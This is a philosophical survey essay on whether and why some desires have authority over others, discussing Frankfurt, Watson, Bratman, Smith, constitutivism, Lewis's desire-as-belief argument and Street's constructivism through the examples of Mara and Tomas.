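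A defender of Frankfurt might say that second-order volitions do not compete with first-order desires. Mara's urge to bet conflicts with her wish to save, whereas her volition is about which of the two she should act on. This is true, but Mara's neighbour may also have firm views about which of her desires she should act on, and having such views does not entitle anyone to decide the matter.

Michael Smith raised a version of the objection against Humeans in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Humeans hold that desires supply a person's ends and that people use reason only to work out how to achieve them. Smith argued that a Humean has no rationale for preferring second-order desires to the strongest ones. If acting rationally means satisfying one's desires, a strong desire to bet should count for more than a weak desire not to want to.

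*Explaining Higher-Order Desires* shows that it is hard for a Humean even to explain where an unwilling addict's second-order desire comes from. Suppose Mara's urge to bet has a strength of 10 and her desire to save has a strength of 6. If she wants to lose the urge only as a means to saving, that second-order desire has a strength of at most 6, because a desire for a means gets all its strength from the desire for the end. But her desire to save also interferes with her betting, so by the same reasoning she should want to lose that desire, with a strength of up to 10. Her desires at every level would then have the same relative strengths as her first-order desires, and her second-order desires would favour the urge overall.

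Alternatively, her wish to lose the urge might be a separate desire that her concern for her savings happened to cause. But then the wish should survive even if she stopped caring about money, sleep and everything else she loses by betting, which seems wrong. The post proposes that the wish has its own weight but is conditional on her other concerns, so that it lapses if they do. This is psychologically plausible, and it explains how a second-order desire can be more than a reflection of first-order ones. But it only gives the second-order desire additional weight, and Smith's question was why a Humean should follow that desire when some other desire weighs more.

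Watson thought that Frankfurt had the order of explanation backwards. People generally ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they want to act on, and they often decide on something they had not previously wanted. If Mara concludes that her evenings are better spent on other things, her reasons for concluding this are also reasons to want the urge not to prevail. Her second-order volition then comes from a judgement about how to spend her evenings, and so does any authority the volition has.

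### Decisive commitment and wholeheartedness

Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He wrote in 1971 that only common sense and perhaps fatigue stop someone from forming desires of ever higher orders, but that she can end the series without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires. Her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves her no further question to settle.

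Watson replied that refusing to go any higher is still arbitrary, and that if commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to courses of action, so higher-order desires are unnecessary. In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, Adrian Piper similarly objects that a person cannot simply decide whether a question remains open, and that her lack of stamina for further self-examination does not confer authority "by fiat" on the desires she happens to have reached. If Mara has been wondering whether life without betting would be dull, she can still reasonably wonder about it after declaring the matter closed on New Year's Day.

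Frankfurt conceded that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", and tried to explain it with an analogy, which Peeters (2016) sets out in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Someone who has added up a column of figures can always check the total again. She stops when her results agree and she expects further checks to agree too, and stopping there isn't arbitrary. Similarly, a person can stop examining her desires when she finds no conflict among them and expects to find none. She then commits herself wholeheartedly to the desire she decides on, which becomes fully her own.

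The analogy is better than Watson's charge of arbitrariness suggests, but repeated checks reassure us about a sum only because it has a correct answer, which the checks tend to find. Frankfurt does not think desires are like this. In his lectures he argues that things are important to a person only because of what she cares about. He therefore faces a form of Enoch's question about the watch, since it is unclear what a person would be checking when she looks at her desires a second time.

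He could answer that it is a psychological fact whether the agent's attitudes would hold up if she thought about them for longer. But then authority depends on stability, and desires are too often stable for the wrong reasons. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, call a desire robust if it stays about as strong through experience, new information and reflection. A desire may be robust because someone has thought hard about it, or because of an addiction or a childhood trauma. They hold that a person's robust desires are characteristic of her, whether or not she likes them, but that robustness has no normative significance by itself. If an addict has a stable wish to be free of her addiction, both the wish and the addiction are part of who she is.

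Frankfurt changed the account again in *The Faintest Passion* (1992). In this version, a person identifies with a desire if she has a higher-order desire in its favour and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Being satisfied consists only in having no tendency to change one's condition. This stops the regress because it requires no further desire or decision whose authority would need explaining. It also suits a dispositional account, since it requires only that the agent lack certain dispositions.

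But people can stop wanting to change for bad reasons. Peeters argues that satisfaction is too weak for Frankfurt's purposes and fits badly with his view that persons are active. In the lectures, Frankfurt accepts that someone may consent to her desires "in weary resignation". If Mara no longer minded her urge to bet because she had failed so many times to stop, she could meet the satisfaction condition and start counting the urge as her own. She might be right to accept it, but her tiredness does not show that she is.

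Perhaps Frankfurt was no longer trying to say which desires have authority. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, reads the later essays as presenting an ideal of psychic health in which wholeheartedness is desirable in itself. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* similarly holds that critics who look for normative foundations often miss his aim of explaining how people can avoid being passive about what they care about. This is probably the fairest way to read him, and being undivided may well be good for a person. But Mara, who is divided, could become wholehearted either by losing the urge or by ceasing to mind it, and the ideal doesn't settle which she should do.

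### Bratman's policies

Michael Bratman kept Frankfurt's hierarchy but put policies at the top instead of desires. A policy is a standing intention that covers a type of situation, such as an intention never to discuss work at dinner. According to Shemmer's (2013) summary in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, Bratman holds that someone endorses a desire if three conditions are met: she has a policy of treating the desire as giving her reasons, that policy does not conflict with her other policies about which desires to treat this way, and she follows it or is prepared to. She does not have to believe that the desire really gives her reasons.

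Mara might adopt a policy of not counting her urge to bet. When she plans her week, she leaves a night's betting off her list of possible pleasures instead of listing it and weighing it against its drawbacks. She does the same next month. If a friend offered her a free bet that could do her no harm, she would decline it because of her policy, whereas she would accept if she had only been weighing the pleasure against the drawbacks. A policy can therefore be a disposition to choose, though a more complicated one than an urge.

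Bratman argues that policies have authority because they organise a life over time. A person who makes plans has to rely in the morning on what she will do in the evening, and settled policies about what to give weight to make that possible. They also help when she has more attractive options than she can pursue, since she can settle on giving one of them weight without first proving it the best. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, notes that rational demands such as consistency apply to these policies, which helps to explain how they can play this role. Mara's urge also extends over time, since it returns most evenings, but the only thing she plans around its return is how to resist it.

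This answers Watson better than decisive commitment did. A policy is not just another desire, and Bratman gives a reason to respect it that does not depend on how strong the policy is on any given night. It also seems to be a reason Mara would accept, since she installed the blocker in the morning to control what she did in the evening.

Sayre-McCord and Smith, who consider this the most plausible version of the hierarchical view, ask whether someone could have such a policy and still believe that the desire gives her no reason. Suppose a lawyer has a policy of giving weight to her desire to outdo a former classmate. She chooses cases and turns down holidays accordingly, but believes that outdoing him is no reason to do anything. If this is possible, it is hard to see why her policy should give the desire any authority. If it is impossible, because having the policy amounts to thinking that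 the desire gives her a reason, then the account relies on an evaluative judgement, which Bratman had hoped to avoid.

Bratman's view is most plausible when the agent has no contrary belief. A student who could happily become either a doctor or a musician may decide to give her love of music more weight from now on, without thinking music the better career. Her policy seems to give that desire an importance in her later choices that it did not have before, and she has no belief that music is better which could explain this. But she does think that music is worth pursuing. The lawyer has no such belief about outdoing her classmate, so her policy looks like a well-organised fixation. The objection therefore leaves policies with some authority when a person's judgements leave a choice open, but little when the policies conflict with those judgements.

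### Tomas's second-order desire

Tomas, who longs to paint and wishes that he didn't, meets every condition in the 1971 theory. He doesn't want the longing to move him to act, and he gave away his brushes to make sure it wouldn't. He therefore has a second-order volition, and he acts against it when he spends an afternoon with borrowed paints, as the unwilling addict does when he takes the drug. Tomas seems to fit the case that the Pomona College notes invite students to think of, in which someone would really be more free if he acted on the first-order desires he wishes he didn't have.

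Frankfurt can't solve this problem by disqualifying second-order desires that come from a harsh upbringing, such as Tomas's wish. He holds that what counts is a person's present effort to define and manage himself, however he came to be that way. He has a good reason for this, since otherwise nobody could take responsibility for a character that other people had shaped.

Requiring wholeheartedness would help if Tomas secretly wanted to keep the longing, because his wish to lose it would then conflict with another desire about the longing. But Mara may be in the same position if she partly likes being a person who takes risks. Perversely, the requirement would also give Tomas's wish authority if his upbringing had been thorough enough to remove his doubts, but not if it had only half succeeded.

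David Velleman raises another possible problem through one of Freud's patients, the Rat Man. As Peeters recounts it, the patient both loved and hated his father, but acknowledged only the love and repressed the hatred. Velleman thought that this response, rather than the mixed feelings themselves, made the patient ill, and that it resembled what Frankfurt recommends. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire in the unconscious, whereas a person can disown a desire and remain fully aware of it. This reply works for Tomas, who knows that he longs to paint. But it is in tension with Frankfurt's own later lectures, in which he describes people pushing unacceptable desires behind "barriers of repression and inhibition", sometimes without realising it.

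Bratman's theory handles Tomas's case no better. Suppose Tomas has a policy of never counting the longing as a reason. He trained as an accountant, keeps his Sundays full and walks past galleries without going in. The policy is consistent, and it has organised his life for twenty years. Sayre-McCord and Smith understand Bratman to put almost no limits on what someone may have a policy of treating as a reason, except on how such policies combine. Shemmer argues that, on a view like Bratman's, any desire that gives a person reasons also gives him a reason to keep that desire. Otherwise he could rationally wish the desire away, and he would lose his reasons to act on it. If so, once Tomas has endorsed his wish to be rid of the longing, he has a reason to keep that wish.

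Tomas's own beliefs might still undermine his wish. Sayre-McCord and Smith describe someone who has a desire and wants it to move her, but who thinks that at least one of these attitudes would not survive rational scrutiny. They find it hard to believe that she values what she desires. If Tomas suspected that he would stop minding the longing after an honest look at it, he would have reason to give his wish less authority. He has no such reason if he is confident of the wish.

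Sayre-McCord and Smith use Huckleberry Finn as an example of someone whose considered views are mistaken. Huck helps Jim to escape from slavery while believing that he is wronging Jim's owner, and he does not endorse the desire he acts on. They think he still acts freely, because he is responding to the humanity he shares with Jim, which is a good reason to help whether or not he recognises it as one. To defend Tomas's longing in the same way, we would have to find something about painting, or about his life, that gives him a reason to paint.

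## The view that authority comes from judgement or reason

The man who turns on every radio within reach, discussed earlier as a problem for definitions of desire, comes from *Putting rationality in its place* (1994) by the American moral philosopher Warren Quinn. Quinn was more interested in what the man has reason to do. In the description that Smithies and Weiss quote in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, the man doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn could not see how this strange state gave the man even a weak reason to turn on a radio, including when doing so had no downside. The state might explain what he did, but it "does not make the act sensible."

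If Quinn is right, a bare disposition to choose justifies nothing, however strong it is. The same seems true of a bare disposition to be rid of another disposition. Suppose the radio man also fell into a state that made him cut the plugs off radios so that he couldn't turn them on. He would have something like Frankfurt's second-order volition, but cutting off the plugs would be as pointless as turning on the radios. On Quinn's diagnosis, he lacks any thought that there is something good about what he is doing.

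Smithies and Weiss accept Quinn's verdict but not this diagnosis. They stipulate that the man acts intentionally. He enters a room if he thinks it contains radios but stays out if he thinks they are wired to explosives. He has no feelings about any of this and can discover his disposition only by watching what he does. They think what he lacks is feeling, because desires give people reasons only by disposing them to feel attracted or averse to things. This explains the case about as well as Quinn's diagnosis does. But Mara feels strongly drawn to betting, so on this view her urge gives her some reason to bet, and her aversion to the urge gives her some reason to resist. We would still need to explain why one of these felt desires should discredit the other.

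### Wanting and valuing

Watson, who objected that Frankfurt's higher-order desires are only more desires, based his own explanation on Plato's idea that reason is itself a source of motivation. He used decision theory to contrast this idea with Hume's view. A rational agent assigns an initial value to each possible outcome, weights the values by the probabilities, and picks the action with the highest expected value. Hume thought reason only calculates the expected values, whereas Plato thought it also sets the initial ones.

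In Watson's sense, to value something is to judge it good, and anyone who values something also wants it to some extent. But people can want things they do not value at all. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She gives the drowning no value when she considers what to do, not even a small one that her other concerns outweigh.

A person can be estranged from a lasting desire in the same way. Watson compares two men who abstain from sex. One thinks there is something to be said for sex and regards giving it up as a loss, but he has decided that celibacy will make his life most fulfilling. The other believes that his sexual inclinations are the devil's work. He doesn't treat them as even a weak reason to have sex, and he thinks he loses nothing by abstaining. Watson admits that complete estrangement may be rare, since even the second man might have to concede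 that sex would be pleasant.

He also concedes that a frustrated desire can be uncomfortable, which gives a person some reason to end the discomfort. But a tranquilliser may end it just as effectively as getting what she wants, so the discomfort does not make the thing she wants worth having.

On Watson's view, one desire discredits another only by expressing a judgement of worth. Suppose Mara came to think of betting as harmless fun but, out of habit, still wished she had no urge to bet. Watson describes a similar case, in which someone brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong still recoils from it after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. She may feel guilty and call divorce wicked, but Watson classes her aversion with hunger and lust, because it persists independently of her judgement. Mara's leftover wish would be like this aversion, and it would no longer seem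 to count against betting. This is good evidence for Watson's view, because the second-order desire remains but loses its authority once the judgement is gone.

The view also handles some cases like Tomas's more directly than any of the previous answers. If he would say, on a calm day, that painting is a fine way to spend a life, then his wish to lose his longing to paint is only a product of his upbringing and has no authority.

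On Watson's theory, people can value having and satisfying their appetites. They value eating partly because they enjoy it, and they enjoy it because they get hungry. Someone who never felt hunger and lived on tasteless capsules would be missing something of value. Similarly, a contented gambler could judge that the thrill of a bet is worth having and be glad to feel drawn to it. Her urge might be just like Mara's in strength, trigger and object. Watson says that valuing differs from wanting in why the person has the desire and what role it plays among her ends, not in what the desire is for.

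The dispositional account left out this difference between valuing and wanting, but Watson admits it is hard to define behaviourally, since both involve being disposed to try to get things. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends she would set out, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. That may also be a disposition, but to judge rather than to choose.

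On Watson's view, Mara's judgement counts only if she is calm. At nine in the evening she may sincerely judge that a bet is worth making, but Watson notes that a desire can colour someone's judgement for as long as it lasts. He then has to explain why the calm judgement should count and the excited one should not. He can reply that judgements, unlike urges, are supposed to get something right, and that craving tends to interfere with this. Subjectivists could not give this answer when Enoch asked them why they idealise, and Watson can give it only if there is something to get right. If all that matters is what a person calmly judges, he has the same trouble as Dorsey with a version of Tomas who has learned to think painting a waste of his life. Watson argues that nobody can step back from all her values at once, since she can reject some only from the standpoint of others. That explains why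 Tomas must have some standpoint, but not why he should keep the one he has.

### Smith's argument from arbitrariness

Michael Smith tried to provide a standard by which a person's judgements could be right or wrong. He began with a remark by the British philosopher Philippa Foot about the siege of Leningrad. The people of the city were apparently not troubled by the thought that only their love of it, which they might not have had, kept the German army out. Foot thought that moral people could be similarly untroubled by being volunteers who happened to love liberty and justice.

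Smith replied, in his contribution to *Dispositional Theories of Value*, that the two kinds of love differ. Someone who wonders why she loves Leningrad and not Berlin can be content with the answer that she grew up there, but someone who fights for justice thinks justice deserves it. If she decided that her upbringing explained her concern for justice and nothing justified it, she could no longer disapprove of a man who cared only for himself, only dislike him, as Smith dislikes people who grin all the time. Smith would happily get rid of that dislike if someone gave him a method and a motive, but he could not feel the same way about his concern for justice.

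Smith counts a concern as arbitrary if a fully rational person could lack it. He was not objecting to contingency in the ordinary sense. A person might never have cared about justice, because she might not have been rational, but reason could still require her concern. The fourth of the original claims defined contingent desires as those a fully rational person could lack. Smith rejects that claim because he thinks a desire has no authority unless reason requires it.

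In *The Moral Problem*, Smith extended this thought from morality to reasons in general, an argument he retraces in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024). He argued that what someone has reason to do depends on what she would want if her desires were immune to reasoned criticism. She is open to criticism if she is mistaken about means, or if she fails to want something she would want if she imagined it vividly. Her desires should also be suitably general and form a coherent, unified set. But two people could pass all these tests and still want different things, just because they started with different desires. Smith thought such desires would be arbitrary and that arbitrary desires cannot justify anything. He therefore required that everyone whose desires were immune to criticism would converge on the same ones.

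"Everyone" has to include all possible rational agents. Suppose all actual people wanted only pleasure. Their agreement would still be an accident of what people are like, and if they had all wanted something else, that would have been desirable instead. Lewis reluctantly accepted a consequence of this kind for his own theory, but Smith wanted to avoid it.

If Smith is right, Mara's wish discredits her urge because any fully rational agent in her position would want to be rid of such an urge. Tomas's wish has no authority if a fully rational agent in his position would want to keep longing to paint. Like Brandt's test, this would distinguish the two wishes without requiring us to judge either upbringing first.

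Rational people surely need not agree about everything, since some like beer and others wine. Smith's solution is to treat a person's tastes as part of her circumstances. Smith prefers beer, but he can agree that if he preferred wine he would have a reason to visit a bar that served good wine. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, counts this as a virtue of the theory, but he shows how much agreement it still requires. He uses Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard considers his dislike of spinach a taste, because he would be willing to eat spinach if he liked it. He considers his opposition to cruelty an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he should come to want to be. On Smith's theory, fully rational agents would have to share the same ideals and agree on which preferences are ideals and which are tastes. Some people want to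 dress fashionably even at times when they won't care how they look, while others think of fashion as a matter of taste, so the theory implies that one group is mistaken.

The same problem arises for betting. Mara wants not to bet even on evenings when she wants to bet, so not betting is an ideal for her, whereas the contented gambler regards betting as a taste. Smith could explain the difference between the two women by counting Mara's wish to be rid of the urge as part of her circumstances. But Tomas's wish is equally part of his circumstances. We would then need to know which parts of a person's circumstances should settle what she does, just as we originally needed to know which of her desires should.

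### No proof of convergence

Smith's main evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. People have resolved disagreements that once looked permanent, and he thought the best explanation was that they were converging on moral truths. Sobel answers that much of this agreement came from arguments with factual or logical mistakes, often addressed to people who were in no position to object or who already shared the speaker's moral vocabulary. Smith would need cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because the reasoning was good. Even agreement among all living people would not be enough, since people could reach it by killing everyone who disagreed.

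There is also a more general reason to doubt that all rational agents would agree. Hallvard Lillehammer points out that Smith's process of deliberation is the same for every agent and gives them all the relevant facts. If they still disagree, the natural explanation is that they began with different desires, and making those desires coherent does not remove their influence. Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows the facts, chooses his means well, and has perfectly coherent aims. If we call him irrational because other rational agents would not share his aims, we assume that he is not one of the rational agents whose agreement is needed.

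Smith now thinks that the argument of *The Moral Problem* leads to a dead end. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modelled on the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises as carefully as he can and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them, and they end up with different desires. At least one of them may have started from bad premises. But to say which, we would already have to know what is desirable, and we were supposed to learn that from convergence. Smith had hoped to exclude reasoners guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now concedes that he never managed to define these faults without presupposing the right answers.

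Sobel also rejects the convergence requirement. If nobody has any reasons unless all rational agents would converge, then Sobel has a reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream he likes over one that disgusts him, only if every possible agent would agree with him about everything else. Smith could weaken the requirement so that each reason needs convergence only on the desire relevant to it. Sobel would still object that liking chocolate better than vanilla is enough to give him a reason to choose it. Smith assumes that rationally optional desires cannot give anyone reasons, which his opponents deny.

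Sobel seems to be right about tastes. Smith is more persuasive about cases like Tomas's, since a man who realised that he wished to lose the longing only because his family despised painting would have reason to doubt that wish. But he could doubt it without believing that every rational agent must care about painting.

### Aims that come with being an agent

Some philosophers have looked for aims that every agent must have. This view is called constitutivism, and David Enoch, in *Constitutivism*, quotes Smith's description of it as the attempt to derive reasons for action "from abstract premises about the nature of action and agency". The model is belief, since to believe something is to take it to be true. Even someone who did not care whether it was raining could not settle the question by believing that it was. If action also has a built-in aim, everyone who acts is subject to a standard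 that does not depend on what they want.

Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that people get their reasons to act from their practical identities, such as being a parent or a teacher. A person can give up any one of these, but she needs some identity to have reasons at all, and she needs one simply because she is human. Korsgaard concluded that anyone who values any of her identities must value her own humanity and, to be consistent, other people's too. In later work she held that action unifies a person. On this view, Mara acts defectively when part of her makes the bet without the whole of her endorsing it. This describes Mara quite well, but Tomas could be equally unified and value humanity just as much whether he painted every Sunday or never painted at all.

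David Velleman proposed a different aim, self-understanding. In his view, agents are inclined to do what would make sense to them, given what they know about themselves. For Tomas, this probably favours the wrong side. He has spent twenty years as an accountant who walks past galleries, so an afternoon of painting is what he would find hardest to understand in himself. He could revise his idea of who he is, but the aim of self-understanding gives him no particular reason to.

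Smith's later theory starts from standards that few would dispute. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (2013), he says that an action is irrational if the belief behind it ignores the evidence, or if the agent's desire for a means does not cohere with her other attitudes. In his 2024 paper, he adds that agents, like parasites, are a kind of thing with its own standard of goodness. A good parasite feeds well off its host, whether or not that is good for anyone else. Likewise, a good agent is good at knowing the world and satisfying her desires in it, and the best agents do this reliably rather than by luck.

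An agent is less reliable if her present self may make her later desires impossible to satisfy, or if other people may get in her way. If an ideal agent's desires merely happened to fit with her later ones and with everyone else's, her success would be fragile. Smith concludes that ideal agents want two further things for their own sake: that everyone has the capacities to gain knowledge and satisfy desires, and that they themselves do not interfere with anyone's use of these capacities. The desire not to interfere does not extend to desires that people could satisfy only by interfering with others.

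This partly separates Mara's case from Tomas's. Her betting uses up money and sleep that she needs for her other projects, so her ideal counterpart has less reason to leave the urge alone. Painting on a Sunday would do Tomas very little harm, and by giving away his brushes he interfered with a harmless desire. But if betting used up nothing Mara needed one evening, her urge would regain its full protection, as a desire does when others had merely outweighed it. Painting would also frustrate Tomas's wish not to act on his longing to paint. If that counts as interference, neither of his desires is protected from the other.

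Smith's derivation also has a gap. An agent is more secure if other people want not to interfere with her, but it doesn't follow that she is more secure if she wants not to interfere with them. Caligula would do best among people who were considerate and weaker than he was. Smith replies that an agent who relies on dominating others is less secure than one who lives among other ideal agents. That is true, but it concerns the company an agent needs more than the desires she must have. Michael Bukoski has argued that Smith's premises for deriving these desires are indefensible, and that his account of reasons cannot give the desires any authority. *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* defends Smith on both points.

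Enoch's best-known objection applies to every version. Suppose that acting has a built-in aim, and someone does not care about it. A philosopher tells him that without this aim he does not count as an agent. He can answer that he is happy to be a "shmagent", which is like an agent but lacks the aim, and ask why he should want to be an agent. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* lists half a dozen constitutivists and allies who have responded, including Velleman and Smith. One common response is that nobody can ask for reasons from outside agency, because asking for reasons is something agents do. Enoch replies that being unable to leave a game does not give anyone a reason to try to win it. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection* questions whether constitutivists need to worry about whether there is a reason to be an agent. That seems fair, since we can criticise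 a belief for being false without first giving the believer a reason to have beliefs.

But someone who is an agent may also not care about the supposed aim. Mara acts intentionally when she looks up the odds, moves money between accounts and bets. If every agent has the aim whenever she acts, Mara has it while betting. A constitutivist can say that she achieves it badly and so is a bad agent, as a leaking house is a bad house but still a house. Mara could accept this and ask why she should mind being a bad agent for an evening. Sharon Street agrees that valuing has constitutive standards, but replies that they do not determine what anyone values.

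### Lewis's result against desire as belief

Watson's theory allows the strength of a person's desires to differ from her judgements of what is good. Lewis (1988, 1996) argued that the standard theory of how rational people revise their beliefs contradicts what he called the desire-as-belief thesis, which says that a fully rational person would want each thing exactly as much as she was confident of its being good. If the thesis were true, strength and authority would coincide in an ideal agent, and her dispositions to choose would reveal which of her desires had authority. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain Lewis's argument and look for ways around it.

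Suppose Mara has applied for a job. Let A be the proposition that she gets it, and G the proposition that her getting it would be good. P(G) is how probable she thinks G is, and V(A) is how desirable she finds A, on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis is that V(A) = P(G), whatever she learns.

Lewis also assumed what philosophers now call invariance, that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. Suppose Mara hears that she has the job. By invariance, V(A) stays the same. By the thesis, V(A) must now equal her new probability for G, which is P(G given A), the probability she previously gave to G supposing A was true. So her old P(G) must have equalled P(G given A), which means that A and G must be independent.

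Mara might at first think that A and G are independent and that each has a probability of 1/2. Then a friend at the company, who knows both the decision and what the job is like, tells her only that at least one of A and G is true. This rules out one of four equally likely cases, and the other three remain equally likely.

| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She gets the job, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
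| She gets the job, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't get the job, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't get the job, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The job would be good in two of the three remaining cases, so P(G) is now 2/3. But she gets the job in only two of the three, and it would be good in one of those two, so P(G given A) is still 1/2. The thesis and invariance together require these probabilities to be equal. Yet Mara did nothing wrong in believing her friend and adjusting her probabilities in the standard way.

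Whatever the numbers, if A and G are both uncertain and start out independent, the friend's remark raises the probability of G without changing the probability of G given A. Hájek and Pettit add that it would not help to say desire and belief need only be nearly equal, or proportional to each other, because changes in belief can make the two sides differ greatly.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), by Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson, rejects invariance. Lewis was working with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which V(A) measures how much someone would welcome the news that A is true. She will not welcome it much if she already expects it. Most people are almost certain that they will survive the day, so they would not be excited to hear that they will, though they would be devastated to hear that they won't. Jeffrey's formula makes this exact:

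V(A) × P(A) + V(not-A) × P(not-A) = a constant

The constant, usually set at zero, is the value of being told something that was already certain. As P(A) approaches 1, the second term disappears and V(A) approaches the constant. Learning that A is true therefore changes how desirable A is, so the argument that P(G) must equal P(G given A) fails.

Lewis argued for invariance by considering possibilities so specific that each one includes a complete account of what is good. One such possibility is that pain is the only good thing and that everyone is about to be in agony for ever. Lewis said he would have to value this possibility highly, even though he was sure it was not actual, because its value depends on the account of goodness it includes and not on his own opinions. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the argument requires propositions that describe their own goodness. Someone can believe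 that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without being committed to the existence of any such propositions.

This seems a good reply, but it has an odd consequence for anyone who keeps the thesis. If V(A) falls as A becomes more likely, then P(G) must fall too, so Mara would become less confident that the job was good merely because she was more likely to get it. Bradley and Stefánsson say that only the scale changes, since "good" here measures the difference A would make compared with what she expected. Her ranking of whole outcomes can stay the same.

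They also give a simpler objection to the original thesis, which does not rely on invariance. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. Someone watching is at least 90 per cent sure that it would be good if Ann were saved, so by the thesis the desirability of saving her is at least 0.9. Saving both friends seems about twice as desirable as saving one, so its desirability should be at least about 1.8, but no probability can be higher than 1. If the watcher were 95 per cent sure that saving both would be good, the thesis would make that only about 5 per cent more desirable than saving Ann alone, which hardly anyone would accept. The thesis treats things as simply good or not good, but being confident that something is good is different from thinking it very good.

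The natural repair is to say that goodness comes in degrees and that a rational person desires things in proportion to how good she expects them to be. If she thinks a holiday is equally likely to be good to degree 2 or to degree 10, she should desire it to degree 6. Bradley and Stefánsson show that such a thesis is consistent with Jeffrey's theory, as long as the content of propositions about value can vary.

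Hájek and Pettit also rely on variation of this kind. Lewis assumed that "A is good" expresses the same proposition whoever considers it and whatever she believes. If the proposition instead depends on the thinker's state of mind, it can change when Mara hears from her friend, and the two probabilities need not diverge. Lewis thought this defence too easy, because with no limits on the change, some proposition will nearly always have the right probability, and there is no reason to think that it is about objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit reply that a defence can be easy and still succeed, and that several respectable theories make goodness or rightness depend on the agent's state of mind in this way. This may save the thesis, but it creates a problem for anyone who wanted judgement to be the source of authority, because Mara's judgements are a less independent check on her desires if what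 she means by "good" depends on what she already wants.

Lewis's result does not refute Watson's theory, because Watson never claimed that people desire things to the degree that they judge them good. The result also does not favour Humeans over their opponents. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, a subjectivist might want to say that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that she believes it would satisfy her considered desires. If Lewis's argument worked, it would refute that claim too.

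The result does count against reading a person's judgements of worth directly from the strength of her desires, even if she is fully rational. On Jeffrey's measure, strength depends partly on how likely she already thinks a thing is. Bradley and Stefánsson make the same point about the economist's measure, which is how much someone would give up to make a thing true. Mara might give up a month's pay to get the job if she were unsure of it, but nothing once she knew it was hers, though she might think just as well of it as before.

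## The view that contingent desires have authority within the agent's own outlook

Some philosophers accept that nearly everything people care about is contingent, but deny that this deprives it of authority. Anyone who asks which of her desires to follow already cares about some things, and she has to rely on them to answer. With a different upbringing she would have relied on different concerns, but that gives her no reason to rely on those now. The people of Leningrad could fight for their city while admitting that they might never have loved it, but Michael Smith thought that a concern for justice could not survive the same admission, because a concern that a rational person could lack is arbitrary.

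### Street's constructivism

Sharon Street has developed this position in the most detail. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) starts from the practical standpoint, the point of view of any creature that takes some things to be better than others or to provide reasons for others. She thinks facts about reasons consist in what follows from within that standpoint. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition, on which something is a reason for an agent to act in a certain way because the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" the agent's other judgements about reasons.

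Street explains scrutiny with a traveller who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and who knows that only a plane will get her there. Street thinks the traveller could not also judge, with all this clearly in mind, that she has no reason at all to board one, because someone who saw no reason to board would not really be judging that she had to get to Rome. If the traveller hasn't realised that she needs a plane, Street holds that she still has a reason to fly by her own lights, although she might deny it, because her judgement about Rome sets a standard that her judgement about planes can fail to meet.

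An agent can test any of her judgements in this way, but not all of them at once. Mitchell-Yellin (2015), in *Aligning with the Good*, compares her to the sailors on Neurath's boat, who have to repair it at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Mara thinks she has reason to save money, to be awake at work and to stop lying to her sister. On some evenings she also thinks she has reason to bet. When she examines that judgement from the standpoint of her other judgements, she finds that by betting she would give up much of what she values.

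So far this shows only that Mara's other reasons outweigh her urge to bet. Discrediting the urge requires a different kind of judgement. Mitchell-Yellin gives the example of someone who wants to dance but judges that dancing is worthless, which undermines her belief that her desire gives her a reason to go to a dance party. Similarly, if Mara judges that betting has no value for her, that judgement undermines her belief that her urge gives her a reason to bet, even when a bet would be free.

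The would-be dancer may also find that her low opinion of dancing fits badly with everything else she thinks worthwhile, and give up that opinion rather than the desire. The strength of a desire is irrelevant to this scrutiny. Mara's urge may move her strongly at nine in the evening, but what matters is whether the judgement in its favour fits with her other judgements.

Strength matters again, however, when judgements conflict. Selim Berker's seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) describes Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street answers that the judgement that is more deeply Beth's prevails, and that its depth depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is among her normative judgements.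 Levy, in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, explains that a deep judgement supports, and draws support from, a great many of the agent's other judgements about what to do.

Berker objects that Street has now assumed something about what people ought to do, although she meant to describe only what valuing involves. Street replies that the question concerns Beth's reasons, and she identifies Beth with what Beth values most strongly and centrally. But someone could dispute the claim that a person's reasons depend on who she is in this sense, so Berker seems to be right. Centrality is still a better measure of a desire's authority than strength, since an urge can be very strong while hardly anything else in a person's life depends on it, as with Mara's.

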